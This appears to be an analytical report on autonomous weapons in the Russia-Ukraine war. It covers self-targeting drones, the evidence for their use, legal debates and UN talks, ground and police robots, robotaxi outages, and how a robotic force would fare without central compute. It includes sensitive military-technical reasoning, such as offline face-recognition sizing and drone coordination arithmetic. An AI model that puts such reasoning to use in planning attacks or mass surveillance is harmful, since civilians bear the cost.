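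People made more of the decisions than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. They chose the gas station, programmed the drone to fly there and decided what kinds of object the model should recognize. The software was meant to find the exact target at the end of the flight, most likely a propane tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects."

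The drone never reached a tank. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The three victims therefore died because of a flying error that a human pilot could also have made, not because the software had selected them as targets. The software may not even have picked out a tank before the drone hit the wall. The case is good evidence that Russia sent a drone built for self-targeting into a city, but weaker evidence that a drone has completed an attack on an object it picked.

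Even the label is debatable under the Pentagon's definition. If the gas station counts as the target, a person selected it and the software only decided which part to hit. But if the drone would have dived at any propane tank it saw along the way, the software selected the target. The code on the module might settle this, but Ukraine does not seem to have published it.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons. Times reporters photographed Jetson modules in two other drones that had not exploded, and NVIDIA confirmed what the modules were. This shows which computer the drones carried, but not what it was doing. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. A drone that uses AI only to navigate to fixed coordinates could also carry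 a camera, a Jetson and terrain images. The list of target types does suggest that the drone chose its own target, but no one outside Ukraine seems to have checked the list.

Still, the account is plausible, because map matching and object detection both work on small computers. Local officials also seem to take it seriously, since the city has put plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, against gas stations and military recruitment centers. Kramer reports that it is unclear why these targets were chosen. These sites may be convenient for tests, because they stay in one place and planners can look up their addresses.

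The choice of aircraft matters more than this one attack because, if Russia decides that self-targeting works, it could add it to a drone it already launches in large numbers. In April 2026 Bondar described the Molniya's AI as ordinary target lock. She cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches. A Jetson would roughly double the Molniya's initial price of about $300, but that is still far below the Lancet's price of about $50,000.

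### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometers. It has been in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted that June and July had cellular modems, so operators could probably reach them at least some of the time. Bondar reports that those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They navigated without GPS, using onboard sensors that included a laser altimeter.

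Removing the modem shows that Russia intended the drone to fly without an operator, but many long-range drones fly to fixed coordinates without a link, so it doesn't prove that the software picks targets. Bondar infers the software's role from the Jetson Orin found inside, the version of the YOLO detector that it reportedly runs, and accounts of how V2Us behave in combat. Her description of the software is not entirely consistent. She writes that it recognizes vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion rather than by "semantic classification", but a YOLO detector assigns objects to classes.

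The best-known account of drones choosing their own targets dates from May 2025. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If this is accurate and no person intervened, the software changed the mission as well as choosing the targets. However, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted one or two months later still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. The version without modems is much better evidence of flight without a link, but it appeared after the reported attack.

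OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects Ukrainian press reports from September 2025 about V2U drones attacking people at a market. Several of the headlines cite the same Ukrainian commentator, known as Flash, so the reports are probably not independent. Some may describe the May attack.

V2Us also seem to fly in groups of six or seven, at different heights and with distinctive markings on their wings. When air defenses knock one out, the others take evasive action and regroup. Bondar suggests that the drones may recognize one another's markings through their cameras, which would let them coordinate without radio, but she acknowledges that this is an inference. The markings could also help Russian crews tell the drones apart before launch.

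Bondar told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but those may have been injuries, or deaths with weaker evidence. Although Zaporizhzhia may not have been the first such attack, it is the first case with a named place, named victims and a computer that investigators could read.

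### Ukraine's own tests

New Scientist reported in June 2026 that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters toward the front line near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that the drones killed two Russian soldiers. This is the earliest claim from the war in Ukraine that a self-targeting drone killed someone. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarizes the account with the caution "if true".

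The main source is the manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has commercial and political reasons to show that the technology works. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step, and he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous weapons. But admitting to a test that many people would consider unlawful or reckless carries some risk for him, so he is less likely to have made it up entirely.

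The instruction to attack everything made the software's task much simpler, because the drones had to find people or vehicles but did not have to tell soldiers from civilians or Russians from Ukrainians. The people who chose the area had effectively decided that anyone in it was a target. That might produce few mistakes on a stretch of front with no civilians, but in a town, where real targets are rare, most of the attacks could hit the wrong people.

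Ukraine has since tested self-targeting in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defense minister, told The New York Times that the targets were fuel storage and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. Meduza reports that no deaths from these attacks have become public. Fedorov was in a position to know about the tests, so his statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous claim, but he gave no hit rate. Fuel tanks are also large and stationary, so hitting them would be weak evidence that the drones could hit a moving truck.

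Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. Fedorov's tests are hard to reconcile with this ban unless it exempts experiments.

### Jetson modules in other Russian weapons

Ukrainian officials have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons: the V2U, the Molniya, the Shahed and the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported on August 12, 2026 that it had found the module in the S-71M. According to The Insider, markings on that module show it was made in March 2025, long after the West tightened its export restrictions.

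The Shahed is a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, which Russia also builds as the Geran-2. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, claiming that a version called the MS001 "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". Ukrainian intelligence was more cautious about an upgraded Geran-2. According to United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, its Nvidia Jetson computer could allow target recognition and terminal guidance. The drone also had a new video encoder, which may mean it could send live pictures to an operator.

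A Jetson looks the same whether it runs a tracker for an operator, a map-matching program or a detector that picks targets. Unless someone also examines the drone's software and radio equipment, the module shows only that the drone had the computing power for these tasks. Bondar went further and called it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

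Disputes over this kind of evidence go back at least to 2021, when a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya in 2020. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, among the weapons used against retreating forces, and described such weapons as able to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not clearly say whether the Kargu-2s picked their own targets in those attacks or killed anyone, but news reports presented the attacks as possibly the first time an autonomous drone had killed people. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to order each attack. The case remains unresolved because no one seems to have published the drones' software settings or flight records.

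### How CSIS's assessment changed

In its March 2025 study of Ukraine, CSIS found that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. In April 2026, Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U drone.

Both findings were reasonable when CSIS published them. The earlier study focused on Ukrainian forces and came out about a month after the V2U reportedly entered combat. Ukraine did not intercept the versions without modems until that autumn, and New Scientist reported on the Bakhmut test more than a year after the study. The later finding concerns only one type of drone, and Bondar describes the overall result as "functional independence" in particular tasks rather than comprehensive autonomy.

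According to Meduza, both armies were experimenting with self-targeting in several types of drone by August 2026, but the only machine vision in large-scale use still required an operator to choose the target. The evidence therefore suggests that drones have chosen their own targets in tests and limited combat use, but not that any force routinely lets them do so.

### The case for self-targeting

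One military argument for drones that choose their own targets is that jamming a pilot's signal can't stop them and they don't expose a pilot to attack. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets for both sides. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out that without Starlink or a chain of radio relays, a long-range drone can attack only places whose location is known beforehand. A self-targeting drone could also search a road for moving trucks.

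SpaceX cut off Russian access to Starlink in Ukraine in February 2026, which gives Russia a particular reason to develop the technology. Ukraine dates the first self-targeting Molniya tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. The timing suggests a connection, though the V2U had already lost its modem in autumn 2025.

Some experts also argue on humanitarian grounds that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone with a camera can examine a target before it strikes, whereas a shell or an unguided bomb hits whatever is below. This reasoning favors self-targeting only when the alternative is a weapon that can't examine its target. Replacing a pilot who is watching live video removes a person who might notice a school bus and turn away. The argument also assumes that the people who choose the target types want to spare civilians. At Zaporizhzhia, the targets the AI was trained to recognize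 reportedly included propane tanks at a gas station, so better recognition would have made an attack on a civilian site more accurate.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that even a 25 percent error rate would not discourage an attacker with enough cheap drones. That makes military sense, because three out of four drones would still attack a suitable target. But out of 1,000 drones, 250 would attack something else. The attacker may see these as a modest extra expense, while people living in the area bear most of the harm.

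### The case against it

The laws of war require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A detector's label "truck" is not enough to judge whether an attack meets these requirements, and without a link, nobody can send the drone word that an ambulance has just stopped beside the truck.

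Self-targeting also makes it harder to say who is responsible. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. If it kills the wrong people, the commander can blame the software, and the programmer can blame the commander's choice of area. But the people who sent the Zaporizhzhia drone had chosen a gas station, and they remain responsible for that choice despite the software's role at the end. Responsibility is much less clear if a drone leaves its planned mission, as the V2Us reportedly did in May 2025.

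The UN human rights office also warns that armed groups and criminal organizations could gain access to autonomous weapons that target people. The parts are already cheap, and a group using such weapons wouldn't need trained pilots or a protected radio network.

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't remove all of these problems. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose 2025 study Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN discuss, point out that software often selects the possible targets a person then chooses from. People tend to trust these suggestions too much, and faster software gives them less time to check each one. An operator who approves every suggestion within a second or two adds little beyond formal approval. The difference between this kind of approval and letting a drone choose its own targets is smaller than the legal categories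 imply, but it matters when something goes wrong, because a person with a working link can still stop the next attack.

### What rules require when a link fails

The Pentagon's 2023 directive leaves out its 2012 rule against selecting new targets after losing communications. That rule would be awkward to apply to the latest V2U, which takes off without a modem and so has no link to lose. The drone's commander therefore has to set every limit before launch.

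Under the 2023 directive, a weapon should still break off an attack that it can't keep within those limits. A quadcopter may be able to fly home, but the designers of a one-way drone carrying explosives have to decide whether it should crash, land or destroy itself. Self-destruction, which Origin Robotics chose for its Blaze interceptor, is safer high in the air than over a crowded street.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict all others. Since 2021 it has said the restrictions should include human supervision, with a person able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A drone with no link can't meet that condition after launch. An attack by V2Us on a crowd would fall under the proposed ban. The Zaporizhzhia drone's reported targets were objects, so it might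 fall under the restrictions instead. Deliberately attacking a civilian gas station is already illegal, whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's November 2026 review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

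The conference ended early on November 21 with a weaker result. Countries gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

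Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC's disappointment seems better founded, because the convention works by consensus and opponents of binding rules can block them again in two years. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties.

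Any treaty would also be hard to verify, because a drone that needs human confirmation to attack can have the same hardware as one that doesn't. An inspector would have to examine the software, which a government could change after the inspection. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the list of targets only because no one had encrypted the module.

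## Can ground robots police or hold a place without remote help?

No ground robot in use seems able to police or hold a place for weeks without human help. Some robots can drive most of a prepared supply route by themselves, and armed ones have guarded positions under remote control. Destroying a target is much easier, because a drone only has to find one object and fly into it, while a force that wants people to obey has to keep its machines among them day after day.

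### What coercion requires

| Task | Perception | Judgment | Physical skill | Does any machine in use do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a marked truck | Follow one object | Very little | Steer into it | Yes |
| Patrolling | See the route, obstacles and people | Notice what is out of place | Cross rough ground, stairs and doorways | Partly, on prepared routes |
| Checking identities | See a face or document clearly | Decide what to do about a mismatch | Make people stop | Partly, with cameras at gates |
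| Detaining someone | Follow hands, bodies and bystanders | Choose how much force to use | Hold and move a struggling person | Apparently not |
| Telling resistance from ordinary behavior | Follow speech, gestures and gatherings | Know local habits and recent events | Little | Apparently not |
| Staying for weeks | Notice threats and its own faults | Know when to withdraw | Recharge, reload and make repairs | Apparently not |

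Interpreting what people are doing is often harder than detecting them. A robot with a camera can count twenty people outside a bakery before dawn, but the image may not show whether they are waiting for bread or organizing a strike. A small vision-language model could describe the scene without a network connection but still lack the local knowledge to interpret it. Organized resistance is also much rarer than ordinary behavior, so most alarms could be false even if the model made few mistakes.

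A ruthless force could avoid most of these tasks by declaring a curfew and attacking anyone outdoors. That would reduce policing to target detection, which drones can partly do. The curfew might keep the streets empty, but people who can't leave home can't run a power plant or bring in a harvest. To make people work or hand over someone in hiding, the force has to check whether they have complied.

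### Face recognition without a network

Fixed cameras can check identities offline more easily than robots can, because they have mains power and see people at a known distance. A small computer uses a neural network to turn each face into a descriptor, a set of numbers that it compares with a stored list. A descriptor of 512 4-byte numbers takes up about 2 KB, so the descriptors of ten million residents would need about 20 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The camera could then open a gate, sound an alarm or record who passed.

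Longer lists produce more false matches. If f is the chance that the software confuses two different people and N is the number of faces on the list, the chance that someone who isn't on the list triggers a false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

Suppose f is one in a million. With 10,000 wanted people on the list, about 1 percent of innocent passers-by trigger an alarm, or 500 a day at a station that 50,000 people use each day. With ten million faces on the list, nearly everyone matches somebody else. The force can require a closer match, but then the software misses more of the people on the list, especially if they wear masks or the light is poor.

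An isolated camera also can't receive new names added to the force's list, or alert the next camera that someone is coming. A local cable network would solve both problems without any connection to a data center. A camera can't physically stop anyone, so it works best with a barrier such as a turnstile or locked gate, and is of little use on an open street with several exits.

### Why driving is harder than flying

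While a drone above the treetops can usually fly straight to its next waypoint, a ground robot has to judge whether each stretch of ground will carry it, often from a camera about a meter up. Ditches are hard to see from that height. If a ditch of width w begins at distance d, a camera at height h captures only the top hw/d of its far wall. For a half-meter ditch 10 meters away and a camera 1 meter up, that is 5 centimeters, or two to three pixels in an image 1,000 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. Mud is even harder to judge, because its surface doesn't show how deep it is.

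The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore makes a navigation module called AI KIT that avoids some of these problems by looking for tracks other vehicles have left, since ground that carried one vehicle will probably carry another. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) explains that the module assesses whether a path is passable, and preset rules determine what the robot does if it isn't. The module classifies obstacles by size and type, without having to identify one as a fallen tree or a wrecked truck. It uses a thermal camera at night.

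The training has to change with the seasons. Tencore began with tracks in snow and moved on to forest roads and broken-up routes in spring, according to LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026) ("Tencore prepares AI KIT modules for autonomous control of ground robots for serial production"). Its engineers are now working on recognizing possible mines, which a robot following old tracks could otherwise drive over.

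Ground robots also lose radio contact more easily than drones. Over perfectly smooth ground, the greatest distance at which two antennas can reach each other in a roughly straight line is about

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers,

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in meters. Two antennas 1 meter high can be 8 kilometers apart. If one of them is on a drone at 100 meters, the distance is 45 kilometers. Real hills, trees and walls cut the ground robot's range much further, and going indoors can end the connection altogether. Satellite internet helps outdoors, as long as the robot has a clear view of the sky.

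A ground robot, unlike a fixed-wing drone, can stop and wait for help, but stopping near the front is dangerous. An operator in Ukraine's Achilles brigade told LB.ua that robots sometimes stop in exposed places when the video link fails, and his side loses them. Missions can last up to a day and a half, which leaves plenty of time for the link to fail. In UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, a platoon commander says the cost of robots matters when three or four are destroyed in a week.

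### From Lyptsi to 2026

The December 2024 attack near Lyptsi is often described as the first robotic assault of the war. Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024) attributes its account to a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade, which carried out the attack. According to CSIS, the robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while drones supported them from the air, and the surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines. The attack showed that remote-controlled machines could destroy a position, but none stayed to hold it.

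CSIS concluded in March 2025 that Ukrainian companies had left autonomous navigation on the ground largely unexplored, but that has since changed. Tencore and the Achilles brigade used AI KIT in combat in late August 2026, on a route that took 17 hours. Tencore calls this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots, although the company had said only "maybe" in an interview three weeks earlier (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). It is unclear for how much of the 17 hours the robots drove themselves.

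Tencore's claims about what its AI KIT module does without a link are inconsistent. LB.ua reports that the module is meant to detect a lost connection and continue the mission using preset rules, even without satellite navigation. But Tencore told Militarnyi that it is still working on letting robots move without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most missions customers have asked for need this ability. The module may already be able to bridge short connection gaps, but not complete a whole mission alone. Tencore had delivered more than 20 modules by November and was preparing another 210.

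Ukraine's Lava regiment says its robot drove 93 percent of a 20-kilometer supply route without an operator, who took over for the other 1.4 kilometers, according to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*. Some reports, including UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, left out the operator's part. Another robot had driven the route beforehand and scanned it with lidar to build a three-dimensional model. The regiment wants each operator to supervise several robots and step in only when necessary.

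Without an operator, the robot might have stopped at the difficult stretch and never delivered its load. If a robot needed help at random, once every 20 kilometers on average, it would complete 37 percent of 20-kilometer trips alone, but it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of completing a week of daily trips without help. One journey is far too little evidence to estimate a real failure rate, but the example shows why a robot that can drive most of a route alone may still be unable to patrol alone for weeks.

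Remote-controlled ground robots have become common. Ukrainian forces used them in more than 9,000 missions in March 2026, according to the Greek news site Newsit, and UA.News reported 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October. Most of the work seems to be carrying cargo. Robots account for at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, and wounded soldiers don't always agree to ride on one.

### Robots that held a position

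The strongest evidence that a robot can hold ground is a Ukrainian claim from late 2025. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports that a robot with a machine gun held a frontline position for 45 days with no soldiers there. A person controlled it remotely, and it received maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. Without that servicing, it would probably have become useless within days. Its job was also easier than policing, since it only had to keep enemy soldiers away from a position where few civilians would be.

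President Volodymyr Zelenskyy claimed in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry and that the soldiers there had surrendered. Soldiers who surrender can cooperate by walking where the machine directs them, by loudspeaker or gesture, while an operator watches. Someone who sits down and refuses to move is harder to handle, because the robot can threaten or shoot them but can't carry them away.

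Operators still decide when armed robots fire. A Ukrainian tank battalion's deputy commander told the BBC that the machines can move and detect enemies by themselves but might misidentify a target or attack a civilian, according to tportal's Croatian article *Naoružani su, napadaju iz zasjede* ("They are armed, they attack from ambush"). Most armed ground robots work over an internet connection. Four ground vehicles went further in an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by detecting, tracking and engaging simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. But this experiment also tested only attacks on targets and did not test whether robots can control people.

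Even the most enthusiastic users of ground robots keep their infantry. Ukraine's Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its frontline troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. In the corps's Operation Vivaldi near Lyman, robots breached obstacles, carried supplies and suppressed enemy drone crews. Ryan (2026) stresses in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* that they worked alongside infantry and did not replace it. The corps had good reason to use as many robots as it could, so its continued need for soldiers is better evidence of the robots' limits than the skepticism of people who don't use them.

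### Police robots

Police robots have done less than military ones. In September 2023, New York's police began a trial of the K5, a wheeled security robot, in the Times Square subway station. An officer had to accompany it, and it couldn't climb stairs. The police ended the trial after a few months.

Four-legged robots move better. Boston Dynamics' Spot can climb stairs and, with an added arm, open doors, but it runs for only about 90 minutes on a battery. In March 2024, police in Massachusetts sent one into a house where an armed man had barricaded himself. An operator steered it through the two main floors and then into the basement, where it found the man. He knocked the robot down and shot it, which cut off its communications. The robot had kept officers out of the line of fire, but it couldn't make him surrender.

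Humanoid robots have hands that could in principle hold a person, but small models typically run for about two hours per charge. Chinese police have shown humanoids on patrol beside officers, but these demonstrations are little evidence of what the robots could do alone. No legged or humanoid robot seems to have made an arrest or patrolled for days without supervision in a public trial.

### The robotaxi blackout

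Driverless taxis are the best civilian test of a large fleet that drives on its own computers but gets help from people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has staff who answer requests from cars in unclear situations. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some first sent the staff a request for confirmation and waited for an answer.

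Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights were already dark, but the cars had few problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended rides and sped up efforts to park the cars or bring them back |
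| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo notes that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops. In more than 96 percent of them, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which is consistent with the city's count of more than 60 cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the onboard software worked most of the time.

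Waymo and the city disagree about how much harm the stalled cars did. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car. City records, which Fast Company examined and the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo summarizes, describe a robotaxi that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and a fire crew that lost several minutes on its way to the burning substation. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. Waymo's count seems too narrow because it leaves out emergency vehicles stuck behind a car nobody moved.

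A fleet that usually needs little remote help can suddenly need more than its staff can give. Suppose 20 staff members serve 800 cars and each request takes half a minute, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car needs help about once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and there is almost no wait. In a blackout, each car might need help after every six minutes of driving. The staff could then help each car only once every 20 minutes, so the cars would spend about 14 of every 20 minutes waiting. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

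The cars could still drive and contact the staff, but there were too few people to answer them. A force of robots could have the same problem if a riot or power cut left all of them needing help at once. If the robots had lost their links entirely, they would get no answers.

Waymo has since added a way to notify its whole fleet of a regional blackout, so that cars don't have to contact staff at every dark traffic light. This relies on a central system and a working data link. A fleet without a link would need to detect the blackout with its own cameras.

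A lost connection may have caused a robotaxi failure in China. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure". evmagz reports that customer service staff mentioned network problems, but Baidu had not confirmed a cause at the time. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. If the network was responsible, the onboard software didn't keep the cars driving, perhaps because its designers wanted cars to stop when they lost their connection.

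Robotaxis also need help on ordinary days. They are among the most heavily tested robots on public roads, but they sometimes misread what people are doing. Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator warned companies that some driverless cars were ignoring flares and cones and driving through emergency scenes. Police in Austin have complained of cars that failed to recognize funeral processions.

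The physical tasks that need a person can be even simpler. Emergency services in Austin received 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, because remote staff could talk to passengers through the speakers but couldn't shake them awake. When passengers leave a door open, the companies pay nearby gig workers to close it.

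## How long could a force keep working after its data centers went silent?

A force could probably keep attacking for weeks after losing its data centers, as long as people charged, loaded and repaired its machines. Its attacks would become less effective as its information went out of date and its opponents learned to fool its onboard models. If all central compute stopped at once, but the machines, the bases and some of the staff remained, different functions would fail at different times.

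| Time since the loss | What needs central compute | What needs a local server, people or electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Cloud software that redirects drones in flight | Piloting and local radio links |
| Hours | Shared maps and logins that run in the cloud | Charging, loading and launching |
| Days | Combining reports from the whole front | Maps, targets and orders for one area |
| Weeks | Retraining on data from the whole force | Repairs, spare parts and retraining small models |
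| Months | Training new large models | Factories, imported parts and new designs |

### Minutes: flights under way

Most drones already in the air would keep flying normally, because neither their pilots nor their onboard software needs a data center. Only drones directed by cloud software would be affected immediately.

In *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, Kaluderovic (2026) imagines a Ukrainian commander sending 800 autonomous air and ground drones against Russian artillery and air defenses. After 18 minutes, jamming cuts the drones' connection to the cloud, and they continue with their preset instructions. Ukrainian sensors detect the Russian guns moving, but nothing can redirect the drones, so they attack positions the guns have left.

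How long a force could keep working depends on where its coordinating software runs. A local server within radio range could redirect the drones, unless jamming blocked that link too. If the data centers failed without jamming, pilots and local servers could still reach their machines.

Orders to attack a moving target go out of date much faster than orders to attack a building. Twenty minutes after someone reports a truck driving at 30 km/h, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of the reported position, a circle of 314 square kilometers. A drone that sees a strip 200 meters wide and flies at 100 km/h covers 20 square kilometers an hour, so searching the whole circle would take almost 16 hours. If the truck keeps to the roads and the circle contains 60 kilometers of them, the search would take 36 minutes.

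### Coordination without a center

Drones can exchange messages by radio without a data center. In a mesh network, each drone relays its neighbors' messages, so a message can cross the group in several short hops. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that Russia invested more in mesh networks after losing Starlink. Mesh networks make drones harder to jam because a signal can reach a drone through others nearby. They help a pilot keep control, but they don't by themselves enable the drones to make decisions together.

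Large groups are harder to coordinate than small ones. A group of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so seven drones form 21 pairs and 800 form 319,600. The drones share limited radio capacity, and each relayed message uses some of it again. A large force would therefore have to divide into small groups that exchange only summaries. If a group splits into halves that can't communicate, both may attack the same target and leave another alone.

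Preset roles need no radio at all. Suppose a commander assigns ten drones to ten targets, one each, and every drone has a 70 percent chance of hitting. They hit seven targets on average. If each drone instead picks one of the ten at random, without communicating, some pick the same one. Each drone then has a 7 percent chance of hitting any particular target, and the average number of targets hit is

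10 × (1 − 0.93¹⁰) ≈ 5.2.

Without coordination, the drones make about a quarter fewer hits. A rule such as "attack the nearest target" could reduce hits far more, because all ten drones might choose the same target. Preset roles avoid this, but no other drone takes over when one fails on the way.

The force could also attack its own side. Since a detector can't distinguish friendly trucks from enemy ones, a commander might allow attacks only beyond a certain line. If friendly troops cross that line after launch, a self-targeting drone with no link could attack them. Commanders can reduce the risk by giving units separate areas and leaving long gaps between their missions, but then they can use fewer drones at once.

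### Swarms that exist and swarms on paper

Strictly defined, a swarm is a group of drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together. In March 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian forces had run small experiments but had not yet fielded one. Drones launched together aren't a swarm if each has its own pilot or route. At the event recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Kateryna Bondar described a Ukrainian fixed-wing drone that carries up to six FPV drones and relays their signals. It extends the pilots' reach without requiring the small drones to make decisions together.

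The most detailed Russian plans came from Kronshtadt, a maker of large military drones. In 2021 it presented Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft meant to direct up to ten small drones. The drones would share data, reassign tasks in flight and replace a lost leader. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that another company would help develop swarm software, which Bondar takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own work had failed. Grom was still in development in 2024, and a year later industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

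Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had fielded these swarms, and members of the Ukrainian military knew of none. She argues that Russia often tries unfinished systems in combat, so the absence of these swarms suggests they never got past the concept stage. The V2U drones that reportedly regroup after losses are better evidence of group behavior in combat, but how they coordinate has only been inferred. A force that lost its data centers today could count on preset roles and small radio-linked groups, but not on hundreds of drones reorganizing themselves.

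### Hours: charging and relaunch

Charging small drones takes little electricity. If a battery holds 150 watt-hours, 1,000 launches need 150 kilowatt-hours, not counting charging losses. A server with eight data-center GPUs uses that much in 15 hours. A small generator could therefore charge 1,000 drones a week, if it had fuel.

Handling the batteries takes far more effort. Suppose a force watches 100 places around the clock with small drones that fly for half an hour per battery. It has to change 4,800 batteries a day. At three minutes each, that takes 240 hours of work, or 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Docking stations can recharge some drones automatically, but someone still has to fix a broken propeller or load explosives. Some weapons also need a person for security reasons. VGI-9, the Ukrainian targeting system, requires a PIN code before each mission, according to CSIS.

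Radio networks need power too. Ukrainian mobile operators have bought thousands of diesel generators for their major base stations, according to UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*. The operators monitor the generators online, but people have to refuel and maintain them, and specialists sometimes have to drive out to start them. A force that relied on such a network could lose it in a power cut even if its local servers kept running.

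### Days: the shared picture

Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared software, gives an idea of what a force would lose in the following days. It began as a digital map of enemy positions. CEPA's *The Heart of War* describes operators behind the front watching live drone video and marking Russian positions on the map for other units. In August 2025 Delta became the military's only operational tool for exchanging data, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025).

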